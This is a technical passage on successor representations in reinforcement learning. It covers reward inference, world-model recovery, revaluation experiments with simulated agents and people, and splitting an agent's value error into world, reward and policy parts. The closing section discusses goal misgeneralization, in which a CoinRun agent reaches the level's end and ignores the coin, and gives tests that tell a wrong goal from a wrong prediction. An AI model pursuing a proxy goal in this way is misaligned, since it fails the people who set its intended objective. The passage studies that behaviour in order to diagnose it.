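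An agent that sometimes takes the worse action reveals more, because how often it does so depends on how much worse that action is. Suppose again that the agent takes x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/3)), where d is the value of x minus the value of y. After "enter", the occupancies of X and Y are about 0.77 and 0.04, a ratio of about 20 before rounding. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 3, and multiplying it by the 3 in the formula gives d = 9, so X is worth 10 more than Y. This calculation requires knowing how the agent turns values into probabilities. Even with that knowledge, more than one set of rewards can fit. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that for one standard type of randomizing agent, the rewards that fit include a freely chosen number for each state at each time. If rewards can depend on actions, these numbers can cancel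 out just as the ratings do in reward shaping.

Methods that return a single reward function have to choose among all those that fit. Following Ng and Russell, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, prefer rewards that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible and that are nonzero in few states. In a 16 × 16 grid, given the optimal policy and the exact transitions, their method found rewards with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true ones, where 1 means the same pattern and random rewards score about 0. The best policy for the recovered rewards matched the original in 94% of states. This is a good reconstruction, but it depends on the preferences suiting the task.

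The most visited state is an unreliable guide to the goal. In the junction agent's row for A, the largest entries are A and B, which have no reward, because the agent passes through them on its way to X. Menezes and colleagues studied agents that had learned to reach a reward in a 10 × 10 grid, and found that predicted occupancies for individual states traced a path to the goal. But when they trained agents for 50 trials with no reward, ending each trial when the agent reached a certain location, the successor features had a similar structure around that location. The high predicted occupancy of the goal in the rewarded agents also came partly from the training method, which repeatedly replayed a transition from the goal to itself.

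An out-of-date table creates a further difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning. After the junction swap, Y is worth 10 and X is worth 0, but the stored table still implies that X is worth at least as much as Y, which was true of the earlier reward. The agent's present behavior is also misleading. It stays out, which would be optimal only if C were worth at least r_B + 0.9r_Y, or 9, but C is worth only 5. An observer who assumed the agent was acting optimally would mistake the effect of an outdated prediction for a preference.

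### Information the agent cannot use directly

After the swap, the junction agent may have all the information it needs to choose correctly. If it has tried every action, it can be inferred from its state-action table that entering leads to B and that y leads from B to Y. Its reward weights give Y a reward of 10. These facts imply that entering is worth 8.1, but the value computed from the agent's stored occupancies is still 0.

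To use the information, the agent would have to recover the one-step model and plan with it, and storing occupancies was meant to avoid that long calculation. With 1,000 states, multiplying one row by the rewards takes 1,000 multiplications, while inverting the table by ordinary methods takes on the order of a billion operations, and the agent would still have to plan.

Wiltzer and colleagues also found that a table can determine something that is impractical to compute from it. They wanted to predict the probability of each of an agent's possible futures. In one example, an agent in a T-shaped maze reaches the fork and then goes back, right or left with probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The ordinary occupancy table averages these three futures. They prove that this average still determines the full distribution of futures, because it determines P^π. But they consider the reconstruction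 intractable in large problems, so they train a separate model to predict the distribution directly.

Related research extracts world models from agents that may not store explicit predictions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that accept many different goals and achieve each with a probability close to the best possible. To find out how often an action leads to a certain state, they give the agent a goal that requires trying the action n times. The agent can meet the goal by reaching the state either at most k times or more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of these options. If the true probability is 0.7 and n is 100, a good agent switches from the second option to the first when k rises to about 70, so the switch reveals the approximate probability.

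Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a transition probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is now the greatest number of successive subgoals in the goals that the agent can handle, and δ is its maximum shortfall from the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate. For P = 0.5, n = 201 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.05. They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. By contrast, they prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

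*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize their choices and to partly visible environments. For randomizing agents in fully visible environments, the proof requires δ to be below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate.

These results do not imply that an ordinary SR contains the whole one-step model. The information about the model comes from the different choices that the agents in the proofs make under many goals, whereas a state table describes one policy. Richens and colleagues note that determining the environment requires the agent's behavior under several goals, much as inverse reinforcement learning requires its behavior in several environments to determine its reward fully.

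They also state that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Conversely, an agent may have learned how the world works but plan so badly that its choices do not reveal this knowledge. Examining its internal representations may then work better than observing its behavior.

Whether to call the occupancy factor a world model depends partly on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for several kinds of model, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Richens and colleagues define it more strictly, as an approximation of P(s'|s,a) with bounded error. An exact state-action table with a known policy contains a world model in this sense, because the recovery formula produces one. A state table for "enter, then x" does not, because it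 does not determine the result of y.

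## Experiments that change the reward, the transitions or the best policy

An observer who sees only an agent's choices can learn a good deal about what it has stored, for example by changing part of its problem and watching its first choice afterwards. Psychologists have run experiments of this kind since the early twentieth century to find out whether rats in mazes learn habits or a map. With the right change, the same method can distinguish between agents that store values, agents that store occupancies, and agents that plan.

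### The three tests

Each test has three phases. The agent first practices the whole task. It then learns about a change near the end of the task without returning to the start. Finally, the experimenter puts it back at the start and records its first choice. The agent has not traveled from the start to the changed part since the change, so it can choose correctly only by combining the new information with what it already knew.

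In a reward revaluation, the amount of reward at some state changes, but the best actions for reaching it stay the same. In a transition revaluation, an action leads to a different state than before. In a policy revaluation, a new reward changes the best action at a later state.

The junction example shows what each kind of agent would do. Staying out is always worth 4.5. The value learner is the model-free agent introduced earlier, and the planner is the model-based one. All three agents have tried entering often enough to learn what follows, and at the end of training they all take x in B. The last three columns give the value each agent assigns to entering after the change.

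| Test | Rewards in training | Change | Value learner | SR learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward | X 10, Y 0 | X falls to 4 | 8.1 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| transition | X 10, Y 0 | x now leads to Y | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| policy | X 4, Y 0 | Y rises to 10 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 8.1 |

The planner is right every time. The value learner makes the wrong choice in A every time, because nothing has changed its stored value for entering. The SR learner passes the reward test because it multiplies its old occupancies by the new reward. It fails the transition test because its row for "enter" still predicts a visit to X. In the policy test, that row also predicts X, which is still reachable, but the agent should now plan to go to Y.

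An SR learner with outdated transitions can overestimate value by expecting a reward that no longer exists. If its transitions and rewards are correct and only its policy is old, it can underestimate the best achievable value but not overestimate it, because its occupancies give the true value of continuing the old policy, and no policy is worth more than the best one. A policy revaluation therefore has to offer the agent something better than before. For the same reason, the earlier swap of X and Y would be a poor test of a value learner. Its stored value of 8.1 for entering would still be correct after the swap, so it would pass by luck.

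### Three ways to compute occupancies

Russek and colleagues ran the three tests on simulated agents in 10 × 10 grids with walls, repeating each test 500 times for each algorithm. They compared three ways of obtaining the SR.

In SR-TD, the original method, the agent corrects one row of M after each move. In the reward test, known as latent learning, the agent wandered through an empty maze for 25,000 steps. A reward of 10 then appeared at one location, and the agent started there 20 times, so it learned about the reward without practicing a route to it. When the experimenters returned it to the start, its values immediately led it along the shortest path. A comparison agent that stored state values and could look one step ahead had learned nothing about the route.

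SR-TD succeeded even though its occupancies described random wandering. A wandering agent reaches the reward sooner and more often from nearby states than from distant ones, so always moving to the neighboring state with the highest value led to the reward. But random occupancies do not guarantee the right choice. At the junction, the randomly choosing agent at first preferred to stay out.

The transition test was a detour task. The agent explored for 10,000 steps and made five trips to a reward before a barrier blocked the shortest route. To learn about the barrier, the agent started next to it 40 times and took one step each time. SR-TD corrected the row for that location, but the rows for earlier locations still predicted visits to the far side, so the agent headed for the barrier when it began again from the start.

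The second method, SR-MB, avoids this mistake by storing no long-range predictions. It recomputes M before every decision from the one-step model and a record of its past choices. Once the one-step model included the barrier, no row of M predicted a path through it, and SR-MB took the detour. It also passed the latent learning test.

Russek and colleagues then designed the policy test to find out whether SR-MB differed from full planning. The agent made 20 trips to a reward of 10, alternating between two starting points. A reward of 20 then appeared in another corner, and the agent started there 20 times to learn about it. From one of the original starting points, SR-MB still headed for the smaller reward. It had recomputed M using the agent's past choices, which led away from the corner with the larger reward, so M predicted no visits there.

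SR-MB's one-step model matched the maze, its reward weights matched the actual rewards, and it had computed M correctly from its inputs. The only outdated input was the policy. The failure is therefore hard to explain if an agent's value estimate contains only knowledge of the world and a goal.

At the junction, SR-MB would value entering at 3.24, 0 and 3.24 in the three tests, so it would pass the first two and fail the third. But it would also fail some transition tests, because a change in the transitions can make the old policy obsolete just as a change in reward can. Suppose the agent has learned to enter and take x for a reward of 10, and x and y then exchange destinations. Entering is still worth 8.1 if the agent switches to y. SR-MB uses the new destinations of both doors but still evaluates the old policy of taking x, so it values entering at 0 and stays out. In the detour simulation,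 the agent's record of its choices included a long period of random exploration, so the old policy still gave some probability to moves along the longer route.

SR-MB also fails partly because its designers assumed that the brain predicts states in the cortex or hippocampus and attaches rewards to them later, in the striatum. This means the brain cannot use rewards while computing M, so it cannot select the best action at each future state. An agent without that restriction could use the same stored information to plan, and it would pass. The simulation therefore shows that computing occupancies without reward can make an agent fail, but not whether the brain computes them that way.

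The third method, SR-Dyna, uses the current rewards to update its successor representation. It is named after Dyna, an older technique in which an agent replays remembered experiences to improve its stored values. Between decisions, SR-Dyna replays remembered moves and applies the update described earlier, which uses the best next action under the current rewards. After the reward of 20 appeared, the agent replayed 10,000 randomly selected moves, and its next move from the start was along the shortest path to the new reward. It also passed the other two tests.

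With too little replay, SR-Dyna, like SR-TD, passed only the reward test, while a value learner that relied on replay passed none of the three tests. Russek and colleagues therefore suggest an experiment that interferes with replay, for example by shortening rest periods or adding a distracting task. If people or animals use something like SR-Dyna, the interference should impair transition and policy revaluation more than reward revaluation.

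Russek and colleagues found some parameter settings that made successful algorithms fail a test, but none that let a failing algorithm pass. A pass is therefore more informative than a failure. An agent that passes the policy test at once, with no chance to replay, is using neither SR-TD nor SR-MB. An agent that fails could be using either, or it could be a planner that has learned too little about the maze.

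The same caution applies to experiments with animals. Many studies have found that animals take the shortest remaining route after a path closes, but this does not necessarily rule out SR-TD. Russek and colleagues point out that the animals usually discovered the closure on a trip from the ordinary starting point, so they could have corrected their predictions for the whole route by direct experience, as SR-TD does. The classic detour experiments from the 1930s also had mixed results. The evidence from people is clearer. In one study with a changing maze, SR-TD matched people's choices poorly compared with planning.

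### People in the three tests

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* explains that researchers often treated success in both reward and transition revaluation as a sign of planning. An SR learner should find only transition revaluation hard. In 2017, Russek, the same colleagues and one more collaborator compared the two in people.

In their first experiment, people watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the second and third pictures of each sequence, with either the rewards swapped between sequences or the third pictures swapped along with their rewards. Either change reversed which starting picture led to more reward. Finally, people rated which starting picture they preferred, and the experimenters measured how far this preference had moved since the first phase.

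The analysis covered 58 people, who each played eight games with a reward change, eight with a transition change and four with no change. Preferences moved further after reward changes than after transition changes (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). They also moved much further after transition changes than after no change (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001), although SR-TD should not adapt to transition changes at all. People took longer to answer after transition changes, as expected if they were doing extra calculation.

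The participants made no choices, so this experiment concerns the storage of long-range predictions and cannot detect policy dependence. The second experiment added choices and a policy test. In an online game, people moved through the rooms of a castle. The first room led to a left or a right room, and each of these led to two of three final rooms containing rewards. People could reach one final room from either side and each of the other two from only one side. At first the largest reward was on the right, and people learned to go there.

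In the next phase, nobody visited the first room. For the reward test, the experimenters raised the reward that people had been choosing in the left room. For the policy test, they raised a reward in that room that people had not been choosing. For the transition test, they changed the available doors so that only the left room led to the largest reward. In all three tests, the correct response was to switch from right to left, and each person had one chance to switch. In a control game, the reward on the right grew, so switching was a mistake.

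The analysis included the 88 of 115 recruits who learned the original task well enough. The odds of switching were about half as high after a policy change as after a reward change (a log-odds difference of 0.66), and slightly less than half as high after a transition change (a difference of 0.80). Both differences were statistically significant. The odds were about 22 times as high after a reward change as in the control game, 12 times as high after a policy change and 10 times as high after a transition change.

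The policy and transition conditions did not differ significantly, but this result does not show that they were equal. The reported estimate and test statistic imply a 95% confidence interval in which the odds after a policy change are between about 30% lower and 85% higher than after a transition change.

The policy condition rules out a simple explanation of the first experiment, that people find new transitions harder to learn than new rewards. In both the policy and reward conditions, the doors stayed the same, and people learned about one increased reward by starting three times in each final room. Yet people adapted less in the policy condition, where the new reward required a different choice in the left room.

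People may also have failed the policy test because they had forgotten where a door led. To pass, they had to remember which door in the left room led to a reward they had learned to avoid, and they had probably used that door less than the other one. Someone who planned perfectly but had forgotten where it led would fail the policy test and pass the reward test. The experimenters checked that people made the best choices before the change, but this does not prove that they remembered where the worse ones led. Asking them where each door led would help to distinguish missing knowledge of the castle from an outdated expectation about their own choices.

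Neither pure planning nor a pure SR could account for the results. A planner should adapt equally well to all three changes, and an SR learner should adapt only to the reward change. The model that came closest took a weighted average of the choice probabilities from an SR learner and a planner. But it had two adjustable parameters, while the pure models had one each, and the researchers fitted all the models to the proportion of people who switched in each condition. We cannot tell from those proportions whether each person mixed the two strategies or some people planned while others relied on an SR. An SR that people had partly updated through replay could also produce a similar pattern.

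Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, replaced the single test choice with 200 rounds to measure the mixture in individuals. In each round, the 100 people in their analysis chose one of two islands and then one of two merchant boats there. Each boat had a hidden probability of providing treasure. Between these trips, one of the four boats came to the player's home island, and the player saw whether it would provide treasure. The player could therefore learn about a boat without passing through its island.

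This information affects a planner and an SR learner differently. A planner values an island by its better boat, while an SR learner averages the values of the two boats, weighted by how often it has recently chosen each. Suppose a player has been choosing the left boat on some island, and the right boat now comes to the home island and gives a reward. The planner raises the island's value if the right boat now seems better. The SR learner hardly changes the island's value, because it expects to choose the left boat again.

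The experimenters also changed the probabilities every 8 to 12 rounds. For example, the boats might give a reward with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 on island A and 0.675 and 0.325 on island B. If the two boats on each island swap probabilities, an SR learner that keeps predicting the old choices values A at 0.15 and B at 0.325, so it goes to B even though the best boat is still on A. In other blocks, the better boats of the two islands swapped probabilities with each other, as did the worse boats. The old choice of boat was then still correct on each island, so the SR learner could still identify the better island.

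Kahn and Daw found that people used a mixture of SR and planning, in proportions that varied from person to person. People relied less on the SR when their future states were less predictable, so they seem able to adjust how much they trust their stored predictions. The estimates depend on the strategies included in the researchers' model, which were planning, the SR and a simple value learner. Kahn and Daw also fitted a model using the default representation, a table designed to pass all three tests by predicting visits under a fixed policy.

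How people learn an SR is less clear. Most research has assumed the SR-TD rule, which corrects only the row for the state the agent just left. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, use reaction times to compare this rule with one that has eligibility traces, which are fading records of recently visited states. These let one prediction error correct the predictions for several earlier states. Traces could help an agent learn a detour faster when it walks the whole route. They would not help with the three tests, because the agent visits none of the earlier states after the change.

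Research of this kind now includes children, who readily learn an environment's structure but often use it less than adults do when planning. In *Children leverage predictive representations for flexible, value-guided choice*, Zhang, Kahn and colleagues examine whether stored predictions give children some flexibility without the effort of simulating each step. If so, a child's failure to plan would be poor evidence that the child does not know how the environment works.

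### A goal that moves from corner to corner

The effects of an old policy also appeared early in engineering research. In 2016, Barreto and colleagues showed that successor features speed up learning when the reward changes. In one of their tests, an agent had to avoid puddles whose positions changed slightly. A year later, Lehnert and colleagues pointed out that such small changes barely alter the best policy, so they do not show how well successor features work when the best policy changes a lot.

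They tested both cases in a 10 × 10 grid, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and slipped sideways on 5% of its moves. When the start and goal moved by only one square at a time, agents that kept their successor features learned each new route much faster than agents that started over. This confirmed the advantage that Barreto and colleagues reported.

In a harder version, the goal moved to another corner every 100 episodes, and the agent always started in the opposite corner. After each move, the agent began exploring again, choosing all its actions at random at first and about 17% of them after 50 episodes. Agents with successor features took an average of 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for agents that learned values directly and explored in the same way. Successor features learned for one corner were therefore still useful for the others, as long as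 the agent could revise them.

Lehnert and colleagues also ran agents without renewed exploration. These agents chose randomly 30% of the time throughout, with 400 episodes for each goal. They learned to reach the first corner, but when the goal moved, they hit the limit of 200 steps per episode and did not recover. When a goal like the first returned, they solved the task easily because they had kept the earlier solution.

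This looks like policy revaluation, except that Russek and colleagues placed their agents at the new reward, so the agents knew about it. In the grid with moving corners, the agent had to find the new goal itself, and its old policy led it elsewhere. Its reward weights could have been wrong as well as its successor features. Lehnert and colleagues say that exploration helps the agent estimate the new rewards. The failure shows that an old policy can keep an agent away from a new goal, but not how much the reward weights and the successor features each contributed.

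The training error for the successor features is more specific evidence about the occupancy factor. It kept rising and falling in the version with renewed exploration, although the grid's transitions never changed. If successor features described only the grid, the agent could have learned them once and kept the error low from then on.

Even so, the swings do not isolate the effect of the goal, because each time the goal moved, the agent also started in a different place and went back to random actions, which changed both its policy and the data it collected. The earlier example with two decision problems avoids these complications because it requires no learning. The successor features of its two best policies differ even when calculated exactly, so more exploration or a lower training error would not remove the difference.

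### Exploration without reward

In all these experiments, the old policy came from an earlier reward. Menezes and colleagues studied what remains after exploration without reward. They based their simulations on experiments in which rats explored a maze or a pool before learning to find something there. In a maze experiment from the 1940s, some rats explored until they reached the place that would later hold a reward. They then learned faster than rats that had explored for equally long but left the maze from arbitrary places.

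The simulated agents used neural networks to learn successor features in an open 10 × 10 grid and in a copy of a maze used by the psychologist Edward Tolman. They explored for 50 trials without reward, then ran 50 more with a reward of 5 at the goal. In targeted exploration, each unrewarded trial ended when the agent reached the future goal. In continuous exploration, trials ran for a fixed number of steps and began from several places. In mistargeted exploration, which the researchers tried only in the open grid, trials ended at the wrong location.

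Agents that had explored in any of the three ways learned the rewarded task faster overall than agents with no earlier experience, and targeted exploration helped most. When the agents saw images of their surroundings, those with mistargeted exploration did worse than every other group in the first few rewarded trials, then caught up. Similarly, in a pool with a hidden platform, rats that had first learned a wrong location were slower at first than rats new to the pool but soon overtook them.

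To find the source of these differences, Menezes and colleagues examined the successor features at the end of exploration. After targeted exploration, the features already resembled those of an agent that had fully learned the rewarded task, especially near the goal. After mistargeted exploration, they had a similar structure centered on the wrong location. The researchers then multiplied the successor features from targeted and continuous exploration by the same, nearly exact reward function. The features from targeted exploration gave higher values at states far from the goal, and in the Tolman maze they led agents to prefer the best action more often. Because the reward function was the same, the difference came from the occupancy factor.

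Menezes and colleagues attribute the effect to the policy dependence of the SR, but their experiment changes more than the policy. Two agents with the same random policy will have different occupancies if one agent's trial stops at a certain location and the other's continues. The continuous agents also started from more places. Only the agents with targeted and mistargeted exploration replayed transitions from the final location to itself, which imitate the time a rat spends confined there. Without these replays, learning in the Tolman maze was slower and less stable, although earlier exploration still gave some advantage.

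The researchers also tested an agent that learned values with the help of replay, and the kind of exploration made no difference to it. They take this as evidence that the effect depends on the SR. But they also say that this agent failed to build a transition model during exploration, so it had little to carry over from any of the three kinds. A stronger comparison would use an agent that learns the one-step model while exploring and then plans with it. If the effect comes from policy dependence, such an agent should benefit equally from all three kinds of exploration, as long as each covers the whole maze.

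Another experiment, by Menezes and colleagues, shows that a less accurate prediction can be more useful. They added one-way doors to the Tolman maze, which kept agents from turning back, and limited each trial to 500 steps. Agents that had no doors in both phases, exploring and then learning the rewarded task, failed to master it. Agents that explored with the doors active and then learned the task without them succeeded. Their successor features described a maze that allowed only forward movement, which was wrong once the doors were removed. But these predictions were more useful than those learned without doors because they pointed toward the goal.

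## Splitting a value error into world, reward and policy parts

Behavioral tests show what kind of prediction an agent relies on, but an engineer who can read the agent's stored numbers can look for the fault more directly. The agent's value estimate is a product of two factors, so if it is wrong, the engineer can compare each factor with the correct one. Barreto and colleagues encourage this when they write that "only the relevant module must be relearned" after a change in the dynamics or the reward. For the delivery robot at the wrong door, the comparison would seem to show whether to correct its map or its instructions.

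### The two-part split

Let ψ̂ and ŵ be the agent's stored occupancies and reward weights, w the actual rewards, and ψ* the occupancies under the best policy for w. The error in the agent's value for an action is ψ̂·ŵ − ψ*·w. Subtracting and adding ψ*·ŵ splits it in two:

ψ̂·ŵ − ψ*·w = (ψ̂ − ψ*)·ŵ + ψ*·(ŵ − w).

The first term is zero if the occupancies are right, and the second is zero if the rewards are right. Because occupancies depend on the policy as well as the world, the two terms may not separate errors in world knowledge from errors in the goal.

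In the junction example, the swap leaves a reward of 0 at X and 10 at Y. The agent's stored occupancies after "enter" still have 0.81 at X, but the best policy has an occupancy of 0.81 at Y, which makes it worth 8.1.

Suppose first that the agent knows the new rewards and where every action leads, but has kept its old occupancies. It values entering at 0, an error of −8.1. The reward term is zero because ŵ = w, and the occupancy term is 0.81 × 0 − 0.81 × 10 = −8.1. Under this split, the whole error counts as an error in world knowledge, although the agent has no false belief about the world.

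Now suppose that the agent doesn't know about the swap and still believes that X holds 10. It values entering at 8.1, which equals the best achievable value, so its total error is zero. But it walks to X and gets nothing, which is worse than the agent with the error of −8.1, which stays out and collects 4.5.

The two terms do not help here either. The occupancy term is 0.81 × 10 − 0.81 × 0 = 8.1 and the reward term is −8.1. But the engineer could just as well have subtracted and added ψ̂·w, which gives

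(ψ̂ − ψ*)·w + ψ̂·(ŵ − w),

and then the occupancy term is −8.1 and the reward term is 8.1. Depending on the order of subtraction, the same mistaken belief about X either lowers the estimate or raises it. Averaging the two orders makes both terms zero, as if nothing were wrong. The orders disagree by (ψ̂ − ψ*)·(ŵ − w), which is 16.2 here and belongs to neither factor alone.

The split can also overstate what an agent knows about the world. Suppose the rewards are the original ones, with 10 at X, and the agent has never tried y. Its occupancies are exact for its own policy, which is also the best policy, and its rewards are correct. Both terms are zero, which suggests perfect knowledge of the world, even though the agent does not know where one of the doors leads.

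### Adding the cached policy

The stored occupancies can differ from ψ* for two reasons. The agent may predict badly, or it may predict well for a policy that is no longer the best. To separate these, let ψ^c be the correct occupancies, in the actual world, for the cached policy c. Then

ψ̂·ŵ − ψ*·w = (ψ̂ − ψ^c)·ŵ + ψ^c·(ŵ − w) + (ψ^c − ψ*)·w.

The inner terms cancel in pairs, so the equation is exact. The world part, (ψ̂ − ψ^c)·ŵ, compares the agent's predicted visits with the true visits under the same cached policy. The reward part, ψ^c·(ŵ − w), is the difference between valuing those true visits at the agent's rewards and at the actual rewards. The policy part, (ψ^c − ψ*)·w, is the true value of continuing with the cached policy minus that of the best policy, so it is never positive. By the difference identity given earlier, the policy part comes only from states where the two policies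 choose differently, which here means B.

The table applies this split to the two agents above and to a third. In the last row, the rewards have not moved, but someone has swapped the destinations of x and y without the agent noticing.

| What the agent has wrong | Its value for "enter" | Best value | World part | Reward part | Policy part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the cached policy | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | −8.1 |
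| the rewards of X and Y | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 | −8.1 |
| the destinations of x and y | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | −8.1 |

The world and reward parts now point to the right faults. The policy part is the same in every row, but its cause differs each time: occupancies the agent has not updated, a wrong goal, or wrong dynamics. The policy part alone therefore does not identify the fault, and finding it requires a further test in which we correct one component at a time and let the agent replan.

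The agent in the top row only needs to replan. If it works out the best policy from its current beliefs about the doors and the rewards, it chooses y. The simulated agent SR-MB failed because it lacked this step. The agent with the wrong rewards will choose x again when it replans, and switches to y only after the engineer corrects the rewards. The agent with the wrong destinations needs the correct transitions. Replanning requires a one-step model, so if an agent stores only occupancies, the engineer has to recover a model from a complete state-action table or let the agent replay remembered moves.

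Testing corrections one at a time can mislead if there are two faults. Suppose someone has swapped the rewards at X and Y and also swapped where actions x and y lead, and the agent knows about neither change. It takes x, expecting to find 10 at X, and arrives at Y, where the 10 now is. If the engineer corrects only the agent's rewards, the agent will choose y and end up at X with nothing. Correcting only its transitions has the same result. The engineer therefore has to try the corrections together as well as separately.

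The three-part split is still ambiguous when both ψ̂ and ŵ are wrong, because the world and reward parts then depend on the order in which they are calculated. In this example, the world part is 8.1 and the reward part is −8.1, but measuring the world part with the actual rewards would reverse the signs. Reporting the differences ψ̂ − ψ^c and ŵ − w before any multiplication is therefore safer.

The world part also depends on the rewards, because it multiplies them by the errors in predicted visits. An error in the predicted visits to a state without reward adds nothing to it, and doubling all the rewards doubles it even though the agent knows no less than before. *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (2023) derives a limit on performance that contains the same product, the error in the successor features times the size of the reward weights, plus a separate term for errors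 in predicting reward. The limit applies even when the agent returns to a task it has trained on. If the weights are large, a small error in ψ can make the features of the wrong policy look better than those of the policy trained for the task.

A theorem by Barreto and colleagues already separates out a policy part. It gives an upper bound on how much an agent loses on a new task when it reuses policies from old tasks. The bound has one term for errors in the agent's value estimates and another for the distance between the new task's reward weights and the nearest old ones. The second term remains even when the value estimates are perfect.

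*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the error in a state's value more explicitly, into two terms. The first is the average error in the action values, weighted by the agent's choice probabilities. The second, called policy mismatch, is the difference between those probabilities and the best ones, weighted by the correct action values. In the setting where the paper reports this division, the mismatch was small for every method, so one method's large error came from its action values.

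That division treats the junction differently, because it counts mismatch only in the present state. For the agent with the old occupancies, the value of A is 4.5 instead of 8.1. The whole difference of −3.6 is mismatch, because the agent stays out when it should enter. It stays out because its value for entering has an error of −8.1, which would count as an error in an action value. The engineer still needs ψ^c to learn that this error comes from a later choice in B.

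### Which policy to compare with

The split works only if c is the policy that the agent learned to predict during training. If c were instead the policy that the agent would follow now, which takes y in B after the swap, the world part would again be −8.1, repeating the original mistake.

The correct entries also depend on the learning rule. Suppose that during training the agent took x nine times in ten in B and y otherwise. Under the ordinary rule, which follows what the agent does, the correct entries after "enter" are 0.729 for X and 0.081 for Y. Under a rule that assumes the best next action, they are 0.81 and 0. An engineer who compared a perfect prediction with the wrong pair would find an error of 0.081 in each entry.

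The engineer has to take c from the training record, rather than choose it afterwards by looking for the policy that best fits the stored occupancies. After someone swaps the destinations of x and y, the agent's stored 0.81 at X is wrong for its cached policy but exactly right for "enter, then y". An engineer who searched for the best fit would choose that policy and find no world error.

If the policy kept changing during training, different rows may reflect different policies, and then no single c makes them all correct. Saved copies of the policy at least show which rows could be current, and they also help in interpreting a training curve. In the grid with moving corners, Lehnert and colleagues measured the error in the successor features against a target that moved with the policy, so the error can rise after a change of goal without any loss of knowledge about the grid.

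### Controls

Four checks follow from the split. They apply to any agent that has an occupancy factor and lets the engineer read it.

The engineer scores the occupancies against the cached policy by running a frozen copy of that policy in the real environment from many starting points, adding up the discounted visits and comparing the totals with ψ̂. In a small simulated world, the engineer can instead calculate the true occupancies exactly from (I − γP^c)⁻¹. A difference between ψ̂ and the true occupancies is an error about the world, whatever the agent's goal.

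A perfect score covers only what the cached policy does, so the engineer also has to probe the actions that the agent does not take. In the junction, the engineer can put the agent in B, make it take y and check whether it had predicted Y. The three-part split cannot replace this check because it can be the same for an agent that knows where y leads and one that has never tried y. After the swap, both can have the same occupancies after "enter", and therefore the same policy part of −8.1 and no world part. The agent that knows where y leads only has to replan, while the other has to find out where y leads first.

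To test whether the stored occupancies hold for other policies, the engineer can compare them with the correct occupancies for several of those policies. If they fit the cached policy well and the others badly, they describe only what happens under the cached policy. The engineer can also replace the stored occupancies and see whether the agent's choice changes. If inserting ψ^c changes nothing but inserting the correct occupancies for "enter, then y" makes the agent enter, the prediction was accurate and the policy was out of date.

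Finally, one can change only the reward, as in the reward and policy tests described earlier. The transitions and stored occupancies are the same in both tests, so if an agent knows where y leads and passes the reward test but fails the policy test, the failure comes from its policy.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports checks similar to several of these on MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model and plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. The team trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the video game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually produced.

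The models predicted well over short sequences for the agent's own policy, but less well over longer ones. When He and colleagues ranked all possible short sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them, the error was largest for the least likely ones. They also used the model from each stage of training to evaluate the agent's policy from every other stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage, and in the two control tasks, early models were badly wrong about later, better policies.

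In a further test, the agents planned without guidance from the learned policy, so the search also tried unfamiliar actions. Planning with the learned model then failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. In the pole task it worked to some extent, but much worse than planning with the true dynamics.

MuZero's model takes the action as an input, so its form doesn't tie it to one policy. Its accuracy still depended on the policy that produced its training data, so one-step models also need the check on untaken actions. However, the experiment scored predicted rewards, which mix errors about the world with errors about reward, so it provides a precedent for the method but doesn't measure occupancy.

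### Claims that knowledge carried over and the goal did not

Researchers often explain an agent's failure in a new situation by saying that its abilities carried over but its goal did not. This is called goal misgeneralization, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments to demonstrate it. In the best-known example, an agent plays CoinRun, a game in which it must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still competently reached the end and generally ignored the coin.

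Langosco and colleagues write that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond to understanding the environment dynamics and the reward function". This applies the two-part reading of a value estimate to behavior, but the same behavior also fits another explanation.

Two hypothetical agents have successor features for "coin collected" and "end wall reached". One gives the coin a weight of 10 and the wall none, and it expects 0.5 discounted coins from going right, as it found in training. The other gives the wall a weight of 10 and the coin none, and it correctly expects 0.5 discounted arrivals at the wall and no coin. Both value going right at 5, and both run past a coin placed elsewhere. The three-part split gives the wall-seeking agent a reward part of 5 and no world part, and the coin-seeking agent a world part of 5 and no reward part, because the coin-seeking agent has exactly the intended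 goal but a false expectation about where coins are.

An agent that wrongly predicts a coin at the end has a different fault from one that assigns reward to the wall. Some would still call the first fault a failure to understand the goal, because the coin is visible and the agent is ignoring its observations. The engineer can distinguish the two by setting the coin's weight to −10. The agent that predicts a coin at the end will then turn away from the end, while the agent that assigns reward to the wall will keep going.

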